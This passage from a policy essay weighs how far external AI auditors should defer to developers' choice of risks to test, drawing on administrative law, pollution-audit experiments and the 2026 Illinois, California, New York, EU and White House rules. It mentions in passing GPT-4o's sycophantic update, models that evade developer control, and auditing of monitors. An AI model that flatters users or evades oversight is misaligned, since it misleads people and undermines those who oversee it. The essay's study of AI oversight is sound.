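This is evidence for deferring to an inspector's choice of whom to inspect. In AI, it mainly supports letting the external reviewer follow its suspicions rather than a fixed or random schedule. It doesn't support the same deference to a developer that claims to know even better where the problems are, because the model assumes a regulator trying to reduce pollution as much as it can. The result doesn't show how well a plant would direct inspections of itself.

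### Coercion

Rehnquist's point about coercion describes a regulator that leaves a company alone. It fits a developer badly, because a developer that skips a test usually still releases the model or uses it internally, and doing so can hurt people who never accepted the risk. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, cite research warning that firms developing advanced AI could cause severe and unpredictable harm to "unconsenting third parties".

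The developer is more like a manufacturer deciding how thoroughly to test a drug before selling it than like the FDA declining to seize one. Taking an action doesn't by itself rule out deference. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court deferred to a board that approved a railway, but the board was not going to build the railway or collect the freight charges.

A developer can reply that a regulator who orders it to run particular tests is the one using coercion. That is a fair reason to require a legal basis for such orders. But it hardly applies to a non-profit evaluator working under contract, because reporting that the developer's list of risks is too short coerces nobody.

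### Public accountability

When a court declines to review an agency, others can still object. Congress can examine how the agency carries out a statute and change the law. When the agency makes rules, it generally has to take public comments and explain its decision in light of them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also gave the president more control over agencies when it overruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo reads the decision as part of an effort to make it clearer who is responsible for government action, though he thinks the Court is sacrificing competence to do so.

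A developer answers to its directors, investors and customers. Bamberger observes that companies are particularly responsive to competitors, consumers and the market. Some of this pressure favours safety, since customers don't want a model that leaks their files, but the pressure is weakest for harms to third parties. The external auditor may be the only outsider who sees a model before release, and if it defers, nobody outside the company will have asked whether the list of risks was sensible.

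### The developer is the party under review

The most important difference is that a developer chooses and runs the tests of its own product, while the FDA in *Heckler* was enforcing the law against others. The court had to decide whether to second-guess the FDA's choice not to act against prisons and drug manufacturers, the possible violators, and the FDA did not clear itself of anything by making that choice. A developer whose tests find nothing can release its model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. Deferring to its priorities is like letting the drug manufacturers choose which rules the FDA's inspectors will check.

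This conflict of interest is more troubling for the choice of tests than for the reporting of results. To hide a bad result, someone has to misreport it, and a colleague may notice, but a company can avoid getting that result without anyone lying if it never runs the test.

Bamberger cites an environmental case, *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, in which a federal appeals court found it particularly troubling that the Army Corps of Engineers had let a private consulting firm essentially write the environmental impact statement for a project in which the firm had a stake. *Seven County* concerned deference to a public agency, so anyone who cites it in favour of letting a private developer decide what to study has to address the developer's stake in the outcome.

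Agencies can also have interests to protect. The department in *Adams v. Richardson* was funding the segregated schools it had failed to police. Developers also lose money and reputation when a model causes harm, and OpenAI's announcement that Astra had met its highest cyberattack threshold suggests that a company will sometimes report an inconvenient result. But a developer doesn't bear all the harm its models cause, so it has a standing reason to look less hard for risks than the public would want.

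### What an outside list would miss

There is still a good case for deferring to the developer, because it has information that outsiders cannot see. It knows what went into training, which safeguards failed in internal use, what users complain about and which odd behaviours its researchers have already noticed. A reviewer who visits for a week knows little of this unless somebody tells them.

Fixed lists also have a problem that reviewers cannot fix by working harder. Bamberger explains that uniform rules about risk tend to be either too narrow or too vague. Specific rules cover a closed set of behaviours and neglect others that might matter more, while general rules, such as his example "Reduce risk 25 percent," give no guidance. Because risks also differ between firms, regulators in finance and data security set broad goals, such as protecting the confidentiality of customer information,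 and left each firm to work out what those goals required. Fixed lists work even less well for AI, because new models acquire new abilities. Stein and colleagues therefore want auditors to have enough spare capacity to keep up with a growing list of dangerous capabilities.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed this style of regulation in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, rather than prescribing a technology or setting a measurable limit on harm. A food processor, for example, has to identify where contamination could enter and set controls there. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach most useful where firms differ greatly and the regulator cannot easily measure the results it wants, a description that fits AI developers fairly well.

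Management-based regulation, however, is a weaker precedent for deference than it first appears. The firm makes the plan, but the regulator sets the goal and has to check that the planning is genuine. A developer that also chooses the goal and shows its plan to nobody asks for considerably more trust than a food-processing company gets.

The sycophantic update to GPT‑4o is evidence both for and against deference. OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy, which an outside list of risks from a year earlier might well have omitted. But OpenAI never turned that knowledge into a test that could stop the release.

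A developer's private knowledge is a better reason for auditors to accept the risks the developer adds to a test list than to accept the ones it leaves off. If a developer says that its new model has begun to hide mistakes and proposes to test for this, the auditor has every reason to agree. If the developer instead says that a risk isn't worth testing because of something it knows, it can share the evidence, and the auditor can judge that evidence instead of deferring.

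### Blind spots without bad faith

Bamberger takes the comparison between firms and agencies further than most writers. He argues that when a regulator sets a broad goal and lets a firm decide how to meet it, the firm exercises the same kind of discretion that Congress gives an agency through a vague statute. Regulators usually control firms by monitoring them and threatening penalties. This works well enough when the command is specific, but it is hard to monitor whether a firm has exercised good judgement.

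He would therefore hold firms to the values that administrative law applies to agencies. A firm's decision should be rational, responsive to public goals, and open to outside review. Outsiders could then examine how the firm reached its decision without deciding every question again. This is close to the hard-look review that courts apply to agencies.

Efficient organisations divide up the work, develop routines and teach people what to pay attention to, and he argues that these habits can hide an unfamiliar danger even when no one is greedy. His most vivid example is the team that ran the Nut Island wastewater plant on Boston Harbor. Management gave them a simple goal, to keep the plant running and stay on budget, and they pursued it with dedication.

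As the pumps wore out, the team used more lubricant, and the oil ended up in the harbour. When grit threatened to clog the tanks, they limited the inflow, which sent untreated waste directly into the harbour. Nobody recorded these diversions as overflows because the waste had never entered the plant. The unit seemed to run smoothly, so senior managers turned to business that looked more urgent.

Every reading inside the plant could have been accurate while the damage happened outside it. A set of model tests can mislead in the same way. Staff at a developer who work hard to improve the scores on a fixed set of tests may stop noticing harms that the tests don't cover, without anyone meaning to hide them.

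Bamberger applies the *State Farm* standard to such decisions and predicts that some would fail it, for example because they overlooked an important aspect of the problem. He cites a survey taken after the fraud at the energy company Enron, in which 45.9% of corporate directors said their organisations had no formal process for identifying risk and another 17% weren't sure. The survey is more than twenty years old and covered companies in general, so it is at most a reason to ask a developer whether it has such a process.

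Bamberger's standard is harder to apply to a developer than to an agency for two reasons. A court reviewing an agency has a written record, but Bamberger notes that the routines behind a firm's decisions are often unwritten and even unconscious, so a reviewer may first have to get the developer to write down its reasons. Bamberger also assumes that a regulator has given the firm a public goal. Without one, a reviewer who says that a developer ignored an important risk needs some other basis for calling it important.

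Auditors who spend months embedded with a client's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions. Bamberger cites a relevant study of more than 4,500 securities analysts. Analysts at firms with underwriting and trading businesses had an obvious reason to flatter companies, yet their forecasts of earnings and share prices were less optimistic than those of analysts at pure brokerages. Analysts who had covered a stock for longer were more optimistic about it. People who like a company may keep covering it, so the study doesn't prove that familiarity caused the optimism. It does suggest that changing how reviewers are paid might not be enough to keep them independent.

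### When the plant pays its auditor

However, the fee matters a great deal in some settings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on environmental auditors in Gujarat that the same researchers ran at the same time as their inspection study. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid.

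Auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

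The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

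Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of particulate readings were above the legal limit. When the colleges took their own measurements at such plants, 59% were above it. The auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

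The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the change wasn't just due to better firms signing up. Some misreporting continued under the new system, with 39% of particulate readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

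This is strong evidence against relying on results from an auditor that the audited company selects and pays. It is much weaker evidence about whether to defer to a developer's choice of risks, because the regulations fixed the list of pollutants and no plant could drop one. False results were also fairly easy to catch, since a second team could measure particulates again. Repeating a developer's tests won't reveal a risk that the developer left off the list.

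The result is limited evidence even about reliance. The researchers introduced the changes as a package and cannot tell how much each contributed, though they argue that the parts depended on one another. Without the repeat measurements, for example, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor. The regulator was also willing to punish violations, and had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. An honest report about an AI model may have no such consequence. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

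AI evaluators who publish their methods and care about their scientific reputation seem unlikely to invent data as the Gujarat auditors did. A more realistic worry is that evaluators who hope to be invited back may accept a narrow assignment, which they can carry out honestly while still giving the developer what it wanted.

### Compliance offices and delegated inspectors

A reviewer can also defer to an organisation's structure. Bamberger draws on research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and others on how American employers responded to discrimination law. Employers set up complaint procedures that made them look law-abiding but changed little else about the workplace. In practice, employees' right to a workplace free of discrimination became a right to have their complaints handled.

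*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see whether judges accepted these structures as proof of compliance. Judges increasingly deferred to the structures, inferring from their mere presence that an employer had not discriminated, without looking closely at whether they worked. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power.

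An AI developer can point to a safety framework, an internal advisory group and a board committee. A reviewer can learn from these how the company makes decisions, but not whether it considered the right risks. Edelman's finding applies most directly to a regulator that reviews only governance documents. An evaluator who can run the model is better placed to notice when a developer with impressive governance has poor tests.

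The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a regulator relying on a manufacturer's staff to do part of its checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to certify on its behalf that an aircraft meets its rules. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

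The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised these employees' conflict of interest in its final report on the aircraft (2020). Boeing had learned in 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the certification documents did not evaluate the system as a complete and integrated function.

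The Boeing case is relevant both to relying on a developer's work and to deferring to its priorities, because a regulator that doesn't know how a system works can't decide to examine it more closely. But it is a single case, studied because it went wrong. The FAA has delegated certification work for decades and commercial aviation has a very good safety record, so the crashes don't show that delegation usually fails. The FAA also had detailed legal standards and could withdraw a Boeing employee's delegated authority. A reviewer without such standards or powers has less reason to defer to a developer's testers than the FAA had to defer to Boeing's.

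Boeing also complicates Stein and colleagues' comparison of nine auditing regimes, most of them American. They describe public bodies in aviation as heavily involved at every stage, from designing the audit to judging the evidence, but a public body can evidently be that involved and still depend heavily on what the company tells it.

Across the nine regimes, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the information was sensitive and checking a company's claims was expensive. They think safety-critical tests of advanced AI fit this description and recommend that governments be directly involved in them. They would leave more of the work on company governance and security to private auditors under public oversight. They compared how governments have arranged auditing but did not measure which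 arrangements work. Their division of auditing into designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it is still useful, because a public body could choose the tests even if it lacked the staff to run them all.

### Deference to a verified audit

Caputo proposes that courts defer to an agency's technical work because somebody has audited it, rather than because the agency claims expertise. He is writing about government agencies that use AI themselves, for instance to help decide claims for disability benefits. He compares the proposal to management-based regulation because both have an outsider examine how an organisation manages its risks.

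An agency would have to keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on, covering the system's purpose, data, performance for different groups of people, attempts to make it fail, and later changes. If the agency met a defined audit standard and an independent party confirmed this, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as bias that the agency's tests had missed. An agency without a proper audit would face more sceptical review.

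Caputo doesn't extend the case for deference to private developers. But an agency assessing its own AI system is closer to a developer's position than the FDA was in *Heckler*, because it chose the system and would probably like to keep using it. He warns that an agency's internal auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they check. He would add outside government auditors and a central review of the highest-impact systems. He also doesn't trust explanations alone, because they may show only that the agency can "tell a good story" about what its system did.

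For AI developers, a similar rule would reward companies that submit to outside checks and let a regulator spend its time on those that refuse. But the presumption could cover only what the audit covered. Caputo would leave the content of the audit to the courts and the legislature, or to a body within the executive branch. If a developer's own safety framework became the standard instead, the developer would still have chosen which risks to test. Whoever writes the audit standard would largely decide which risks take priority.

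The proposal is untested, and Caputo says it would fail if the cost of auditing rose as fast as the complexity of the systems, since agencies would then have gained another layer of paperwork. The case of the Gujarat auditors suggests a further condition for private developers, that someone else should select and pay the auditor. A legal presumption would make a favourable audit more valuable, so a developer that could choose its own auditor would have more reason to look for a lenient one.

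## What current laws and commitments leave to the developer

Before an external auditor questions a developer's testing priorities, it has to know what the law, code or agreement it works under allows. Most of what matters is who names the risks, who chooses the auditor, what standard the audit applies, and whether the auditor may go beyond that standard. The rules that governments and companies had adopted by December 2026 differ on these points, but all of them leave much of the choice to the developer.

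### Illinois requires an audit of compliance

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each developer will have to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

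The legislature named the worst outcomes itself. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

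- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a great deal. It would almost certainly not cover the sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, because encouraging rash decisions in many separate conversations is not a single incident of any of these kinds.

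The Illinois definition also covers some risks that a company may have left off its own list. It expressly includes nuclear weapons and models that evade control, while OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves nuclear weapons and self-replication off its main list. The framework also sets a far higher bar for severe harm than Illinois does. OpenAI could write a separate document for state law, as it did for Europe, but comparing the company's list with the statute would still be a sensible first step for an auditor.

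The developer decides nearly everything else. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of third parties to assess risk. Because the law says "approaches", a company can meet this requirement by describing an approach. The law doesn't prescribe any test, passing score or amount of effort, or require an outsider to test the model.

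The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the results. These protections are useful, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

The auditor checks the developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Since the section obliges the developer to follow its own framework, much of the audit will compare what the developer did with what it promised. The rest will cover duties set by the law itself, such as publishing a summary of risk assessments with each new model and making no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's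 internal controls.

The law is less clear on whether the auditor may criticise the choice of tests. On a narrow reading, such criticism has no place in the statutory report, because the law calls for recommendations only on how the developer can better ensure compliance. But the text also supports a wider reading. It defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that ignored one of the three kinds of catastrophe might not satisfy the definition. Another provision lets companies comply through an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule includes audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that the Illinois General Assembly expected the state's own audits to examine that assessment too.

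The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its obligations, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to review them at its offices and may restrict note-taking. The law doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor who wanted to investigate a risk outside the statutory definition would have no clear right to the developer's help.

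### California and New York regulate the framework but require no audit

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It too requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" safety, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

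New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of both that act and California's SB 53. The main difference is the audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

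In California and New York, the legislature names the catastrophes, but the developer chooses the tests and doesn't have to hire anyone to check them. An evaluator's mandate there comes from its contract with the developer. Each state's attorney general can ask whether the developer kept its promises but has little basis in these statutes for objecting that it promised too few tests.

AB 1405, one of two laws about auditors that California added in September 2026, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of controls, processes or systems "that are necessary for compliance with state law". That seems to include an audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to commission one.

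A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. It may not audit its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who held a responsible role in the audited activity at the company within the past 12 months. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

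AB 1405 also requires the auditor to report the limitations of its work, including matters "within the scope of the audit that were not assessed". This rule works well when an auditor agreed to examine cyberattacks but ran out of time. It gives less protection when the auditor and the developer left cyberattacks out of the scope from the start, because it covers only matters within the scope. The report must state the scope, so a careful reader could notice the gap, but the auditor need not explain it.

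The other law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state will recognise as expert in assessing AI risks. Its history shows that a legislature can give up much of its influence over testing priorities while keeping a bill's general purpose. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models. Each applicant would have needed a plan for specific risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of the developer's control. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

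Legislators later considered a state commission that would write standards for assessing models. It would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced" standards for developers that did substantially more, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law includes neither the commission nor the presumption. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating the auditors, and each applicant will propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit, an audit will be relevant evidence but will not settle the case.

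SB 813 gives an expert auditor more room to set its own priorities than the Illinois law does, because the state recognises the auditor's ability to assess risks as well as compliance. But using one of these auditors is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, so a developer that dislikes one auditor's methods can hire another or go without.

### Europe names more risks and can test for itself

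The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act defines these as large-scale risks arising from a model's advanced capabilities or wide reach, including harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than the American list of catastrophes. The Act also gives a public body the power to evaluate models.

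A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It lists the risks the model might pose, starting from the broad categories in the act and taking account of information about similar models, including past incidents. A company can't drop any of the four named risks on the grounds that it fails to meet the company's own criteria. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its main framework, but the Code requires every signatory to cover harmful manipulation. Signatories keep considerable freedom over how they rank other risks, and they decide what levels of risk are acceptable, but they must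 justify these decisions to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises such models.

The Code is also stricter than American law about outside testing. Its Appendix 3.5, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". It exempts a company if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through assessment, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The company still appoints the evaluator, who tests for risks that the company's assessment has identified. The appendix doesn't require the evaluator to check whether the company's list of risks is complete.

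The AI Office has more freedom. Under Article 92 of the act, it can evaluate a model to check whether the developer has complied, if the documents it requested were not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at European level, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel. An investigation of systemic risks can cover a risk that the developer never listed. For either kind of evaluation, the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

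Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It has the power to evaluate models but no duty to, and the AI Office has to decide which ones deserve its limited time. If the office relies on company reports to choose, it may overlook a risk that the company missed. The scientific panel's warnings are useful because they can come from people who had no part in writing the company's list of risks.

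Companies may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. The act still binds them, and they have to show in some other way that they comply. A reviewer can't assume that a company that hasn't signed has promised to assess the four named risks or to use external evaluators.

### The White House Accord leaves the standard to the company

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding.

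The Accord has four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The word "like" makes these areas examples, so the list sets no clear minimum, but anyone may still examine more.

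The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The auditor can report that a monitor built to catch cyberattacks misses half of them, but this wording doesn't call for asking why the company has no monitor for manipulation. One commitment does state an outcome, that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could reasonably look for any such failure, whether or not the company had designed a control for it.

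Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. In early December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The companies are to write the minimum standards themselves, and the quality of the audits will depend heavily on those standards.

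The White House has worked on a separate voluntary process for reviewing models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) traces it to a presidential order in June. In August, Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the details and would share them only with companies that might take part. Outsiders can't tell which risks the review covers, so an auditor should not treat a company's participation as evidence that the government has approved its testing priorities.

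### The words that keep the choice with the company

Company frameworks matter more because so many of these mandates refer back to them. Their clauses on outside testing are short. Charnock and colleagues quote three:

- Anthropic will have evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate";
- OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible";
- Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate".

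A compliance auditor will find it hard to show that a company broke any of these promises. If Anthropic used no external party for a model, it could say that none was appropriate, and the auditor, like the court in *Heckler*, would have no meaningful standard to apply. OpenAI's wording is slightly easier to check because an auditor can ask whether a qualified evaluator was available at the time. But what counts as "feasible" still depends on the launch date, which the company sets.

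Words like "appropriate" have some force. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a statute that required the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Court held that the agency had acted unreasonably by treating cost as irrelevant, because deciding what is appropriate requires attention to the relevant factors. That ruling concerned a court's review under a federal statute, so it doesn't directly apply to an auditor reading a contract or company policy. But an auditor can still ask when the company considered outside testing, who decided against it and why. If nobody considered it, the company can't credibly claim to have judged it inappropriate.

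### Should auditors hold a company to its own framework?

In June 2026, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, proposed that certified auditors check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Critics answer that a company can pass such an audit by promising little.

There is a good case for Ball's approach. A company may publish an impressive framework and then skip a promised test under pressure to launch, and outsiders can seldom tell. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described evaluators embedded in the company as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. A written promise also gives the auditor something definite to check, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. Auditors can start checking these promises before any public body has agreed on the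 right tests for a technology that keeps changing.

The critics are right that passing an audit is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one developer promises laboratory studies of biological risk for every major model, completes nine out of ten, and tells the auditor that it missed the tenth. Another promises biological testing "as appropriate" and does none. The auditor may report a material deviation for the first and none for the second, although the first has much better evidence about its models. Readers who see only the audit results would draw the wrong conclusion. Edelman found that judges made a similar mistake about employers' complaint procedures.

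Such audits might also make frameworks worse. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer can reduce that risk by promising less. The penalties are a weak incentive, since $3 million is at most 0.6% of the revenue of any company the law covers. A published finding that the company broke a safety promise could cost it much more, so its lawyers would have good reason to prefer vague language.

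The Illinois law partly answers this objection. It requires every framework to address ten subjects, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers, journalists and regulators can therefore see when a company lowers its ambitions. *FCC v. Fox* similarly requires agencies to explain changes of policy. But a court can reject an agency's reasons as inadequate, while the Illinois law doesn't assign anyone to approve a developer's new framework or decide whether the justification is adequate.

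The dispute is partly about how people will interpret the audit. Ball's auditors could provide valuable evidence that a company keeps its commitments, as long as nobody presents their report as evidence that the company committed to enough. Judging whether it did requires either a standard the company didn't write, such as the Code's four named risks, or an auditor allowed to give a separate opinion on the framework.

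Before accepting this kind of engagement, members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants must establish that the criteria they will apply are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants work under the institute's standards, and the Illinois requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" arguably supports using them too. The phrase "as appropriate" is hard to measure, and a framework is probably incomplete if it omits a catastrophe named in the statute. An auditor following this rule would have to judge whether a developer's framework was fit to serve as a standard before certifying that the developer had met it.

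The table compares the regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime and status | Who names the risks | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Standard | May the reviewer go beyond it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: enacted; audits from 2028 | Legislature names catastrophes; developer sets thresholds and tests | Developer | Statutory duties, including compliance with the developer's own framework | Unclear; the text gives some support for checking the risk assessment |
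| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Legislature names catastrophes; developer sets thresholds and tests | No audit required | Statutory duties and the developer's framework, enforced by the attorney general | No auditor's mandate |
| California AB 1405: enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | The law or framework behind each audit | Usually the developer; the auditor must register | Recognised industry standards, where appropriate ones exist | Depends on the agreed scope |
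| California SB 813: enacted; designation criteria due by 2028 | Largely the auditor, through its own methods | Developer, if it wants an audit; the state designates eligible auditors | Methods the auditor proposes when it applies to the state | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| New York RAISE Act: enacted; in effect from January 2027 | Legislature names catastrophes; developer sets thresholds and tests | No audit required | Statutory duties and the developer's framework | No auditor's mandate |
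| EU Code of Practice: voluntary; in use since 2025 | Code names four risks; developer must look for others | Developer, with exceptions to the duty to appoint | The Code's requirements for model evaluations | Not under Appendix 3.5 alone |
| EU AI Act, Article 92: enforcement powers from August 2026 | Act defines systemic risk; AI Office may investigate any such risk | AI Office, which may appoint experts | The act's duties, or the systemic risk under investigation | Yes, within the act's definition of systemic risk |
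| White House Accord: voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Accord gives examples; company decides | Company | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | Not expressly, except perhaps on unintended hacking or access |

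## Deciding how much to rely on the developer

Once an external reviewer knows what its mandate allows, it has to decide whether to accept the developer's testing priorities and whether to use the developer's test results. Economists have a simple model of when to let someone else choose, and financial auditors have detailed rules for using someone else's evidence.

### The cost of deferring and the cost of overriding

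The economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of delegation in the late 1970s. He considered a principal who can let an agent make a decision, where the agent knows more about the right choice but wants something slightly different. Here the auditor is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the decision is what share of the developer's test budget should go to one risk, such as cyberattacks.

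Suppose the developer knows the right share exactly but prefers to spend *b* percentage points less, perhaps because a bad result could delay a launch. We call *b* the developer's bias. The reviewer wants the right share but can only estimate it. The estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation, or typical error, of σ (sigma) points. The usual version of the model assumes quadratic loss, which means the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so missing by 20 points is four times as bad as missing by 10.

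If the reviewer defers, the share is always wrong by *b*, so the squared error is *b*². If the reviewer uses its own estimate instead, the average squared error is σ², the variance of that estimate. The reviewer should therefore defer whenever the developer's bias is smaller than the reviewer's typical error, σ.

If σ is 15 points, overriding the developer gives a loss of 15² = 225. When the developer's bias is 10 points, deferring gives a loss of only 100, so the reviewer should defer even though it knows the developer is spending too little. When the bias is 20 points, the loss from deferring rises to 400, and the reviewer should override even though the developer knows more. A critic who shows that the developer has a conflict of interest must therefore also show that the resulting bias is large compared with the reviewer's uncertainty.

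Developers make mistakes too. If the developer's estimate has a bias of 10 points and a standard deviation of 12, deferring gives an expected squared error of 10² + 12² = 244, compared with 225 for overriding, so the reviewer should narrowly prefer to override. Errors this large are most likely with new kinds of risk, which the developer may understand little better than anyone else. The reviewer may also be biased. A reviewer who wants another contract may lean towards what the developer would like, as the auditors of polluting plants did in Gujarat, and the expected squared error from overriding is then higher than 225.

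In *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz found that few of the standard results from delegation models depend on the principal being averse to risk. Many depend on a less noticed assumption, that the principal faces the same uncertainty whichever policy it picks. That assumption is doubtful for AI testing, because a reviewer can predict the results of another round of a familiar test much better than those of a new kind of test.

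### When the bias is uncertain or hidden

If the reviewer knows that the developer always spends 20 points too little, it can add 20 points to the developer's figure and get the right share. This is better than deferring or overriding, but it works only while the developer doesn't expect the correction.

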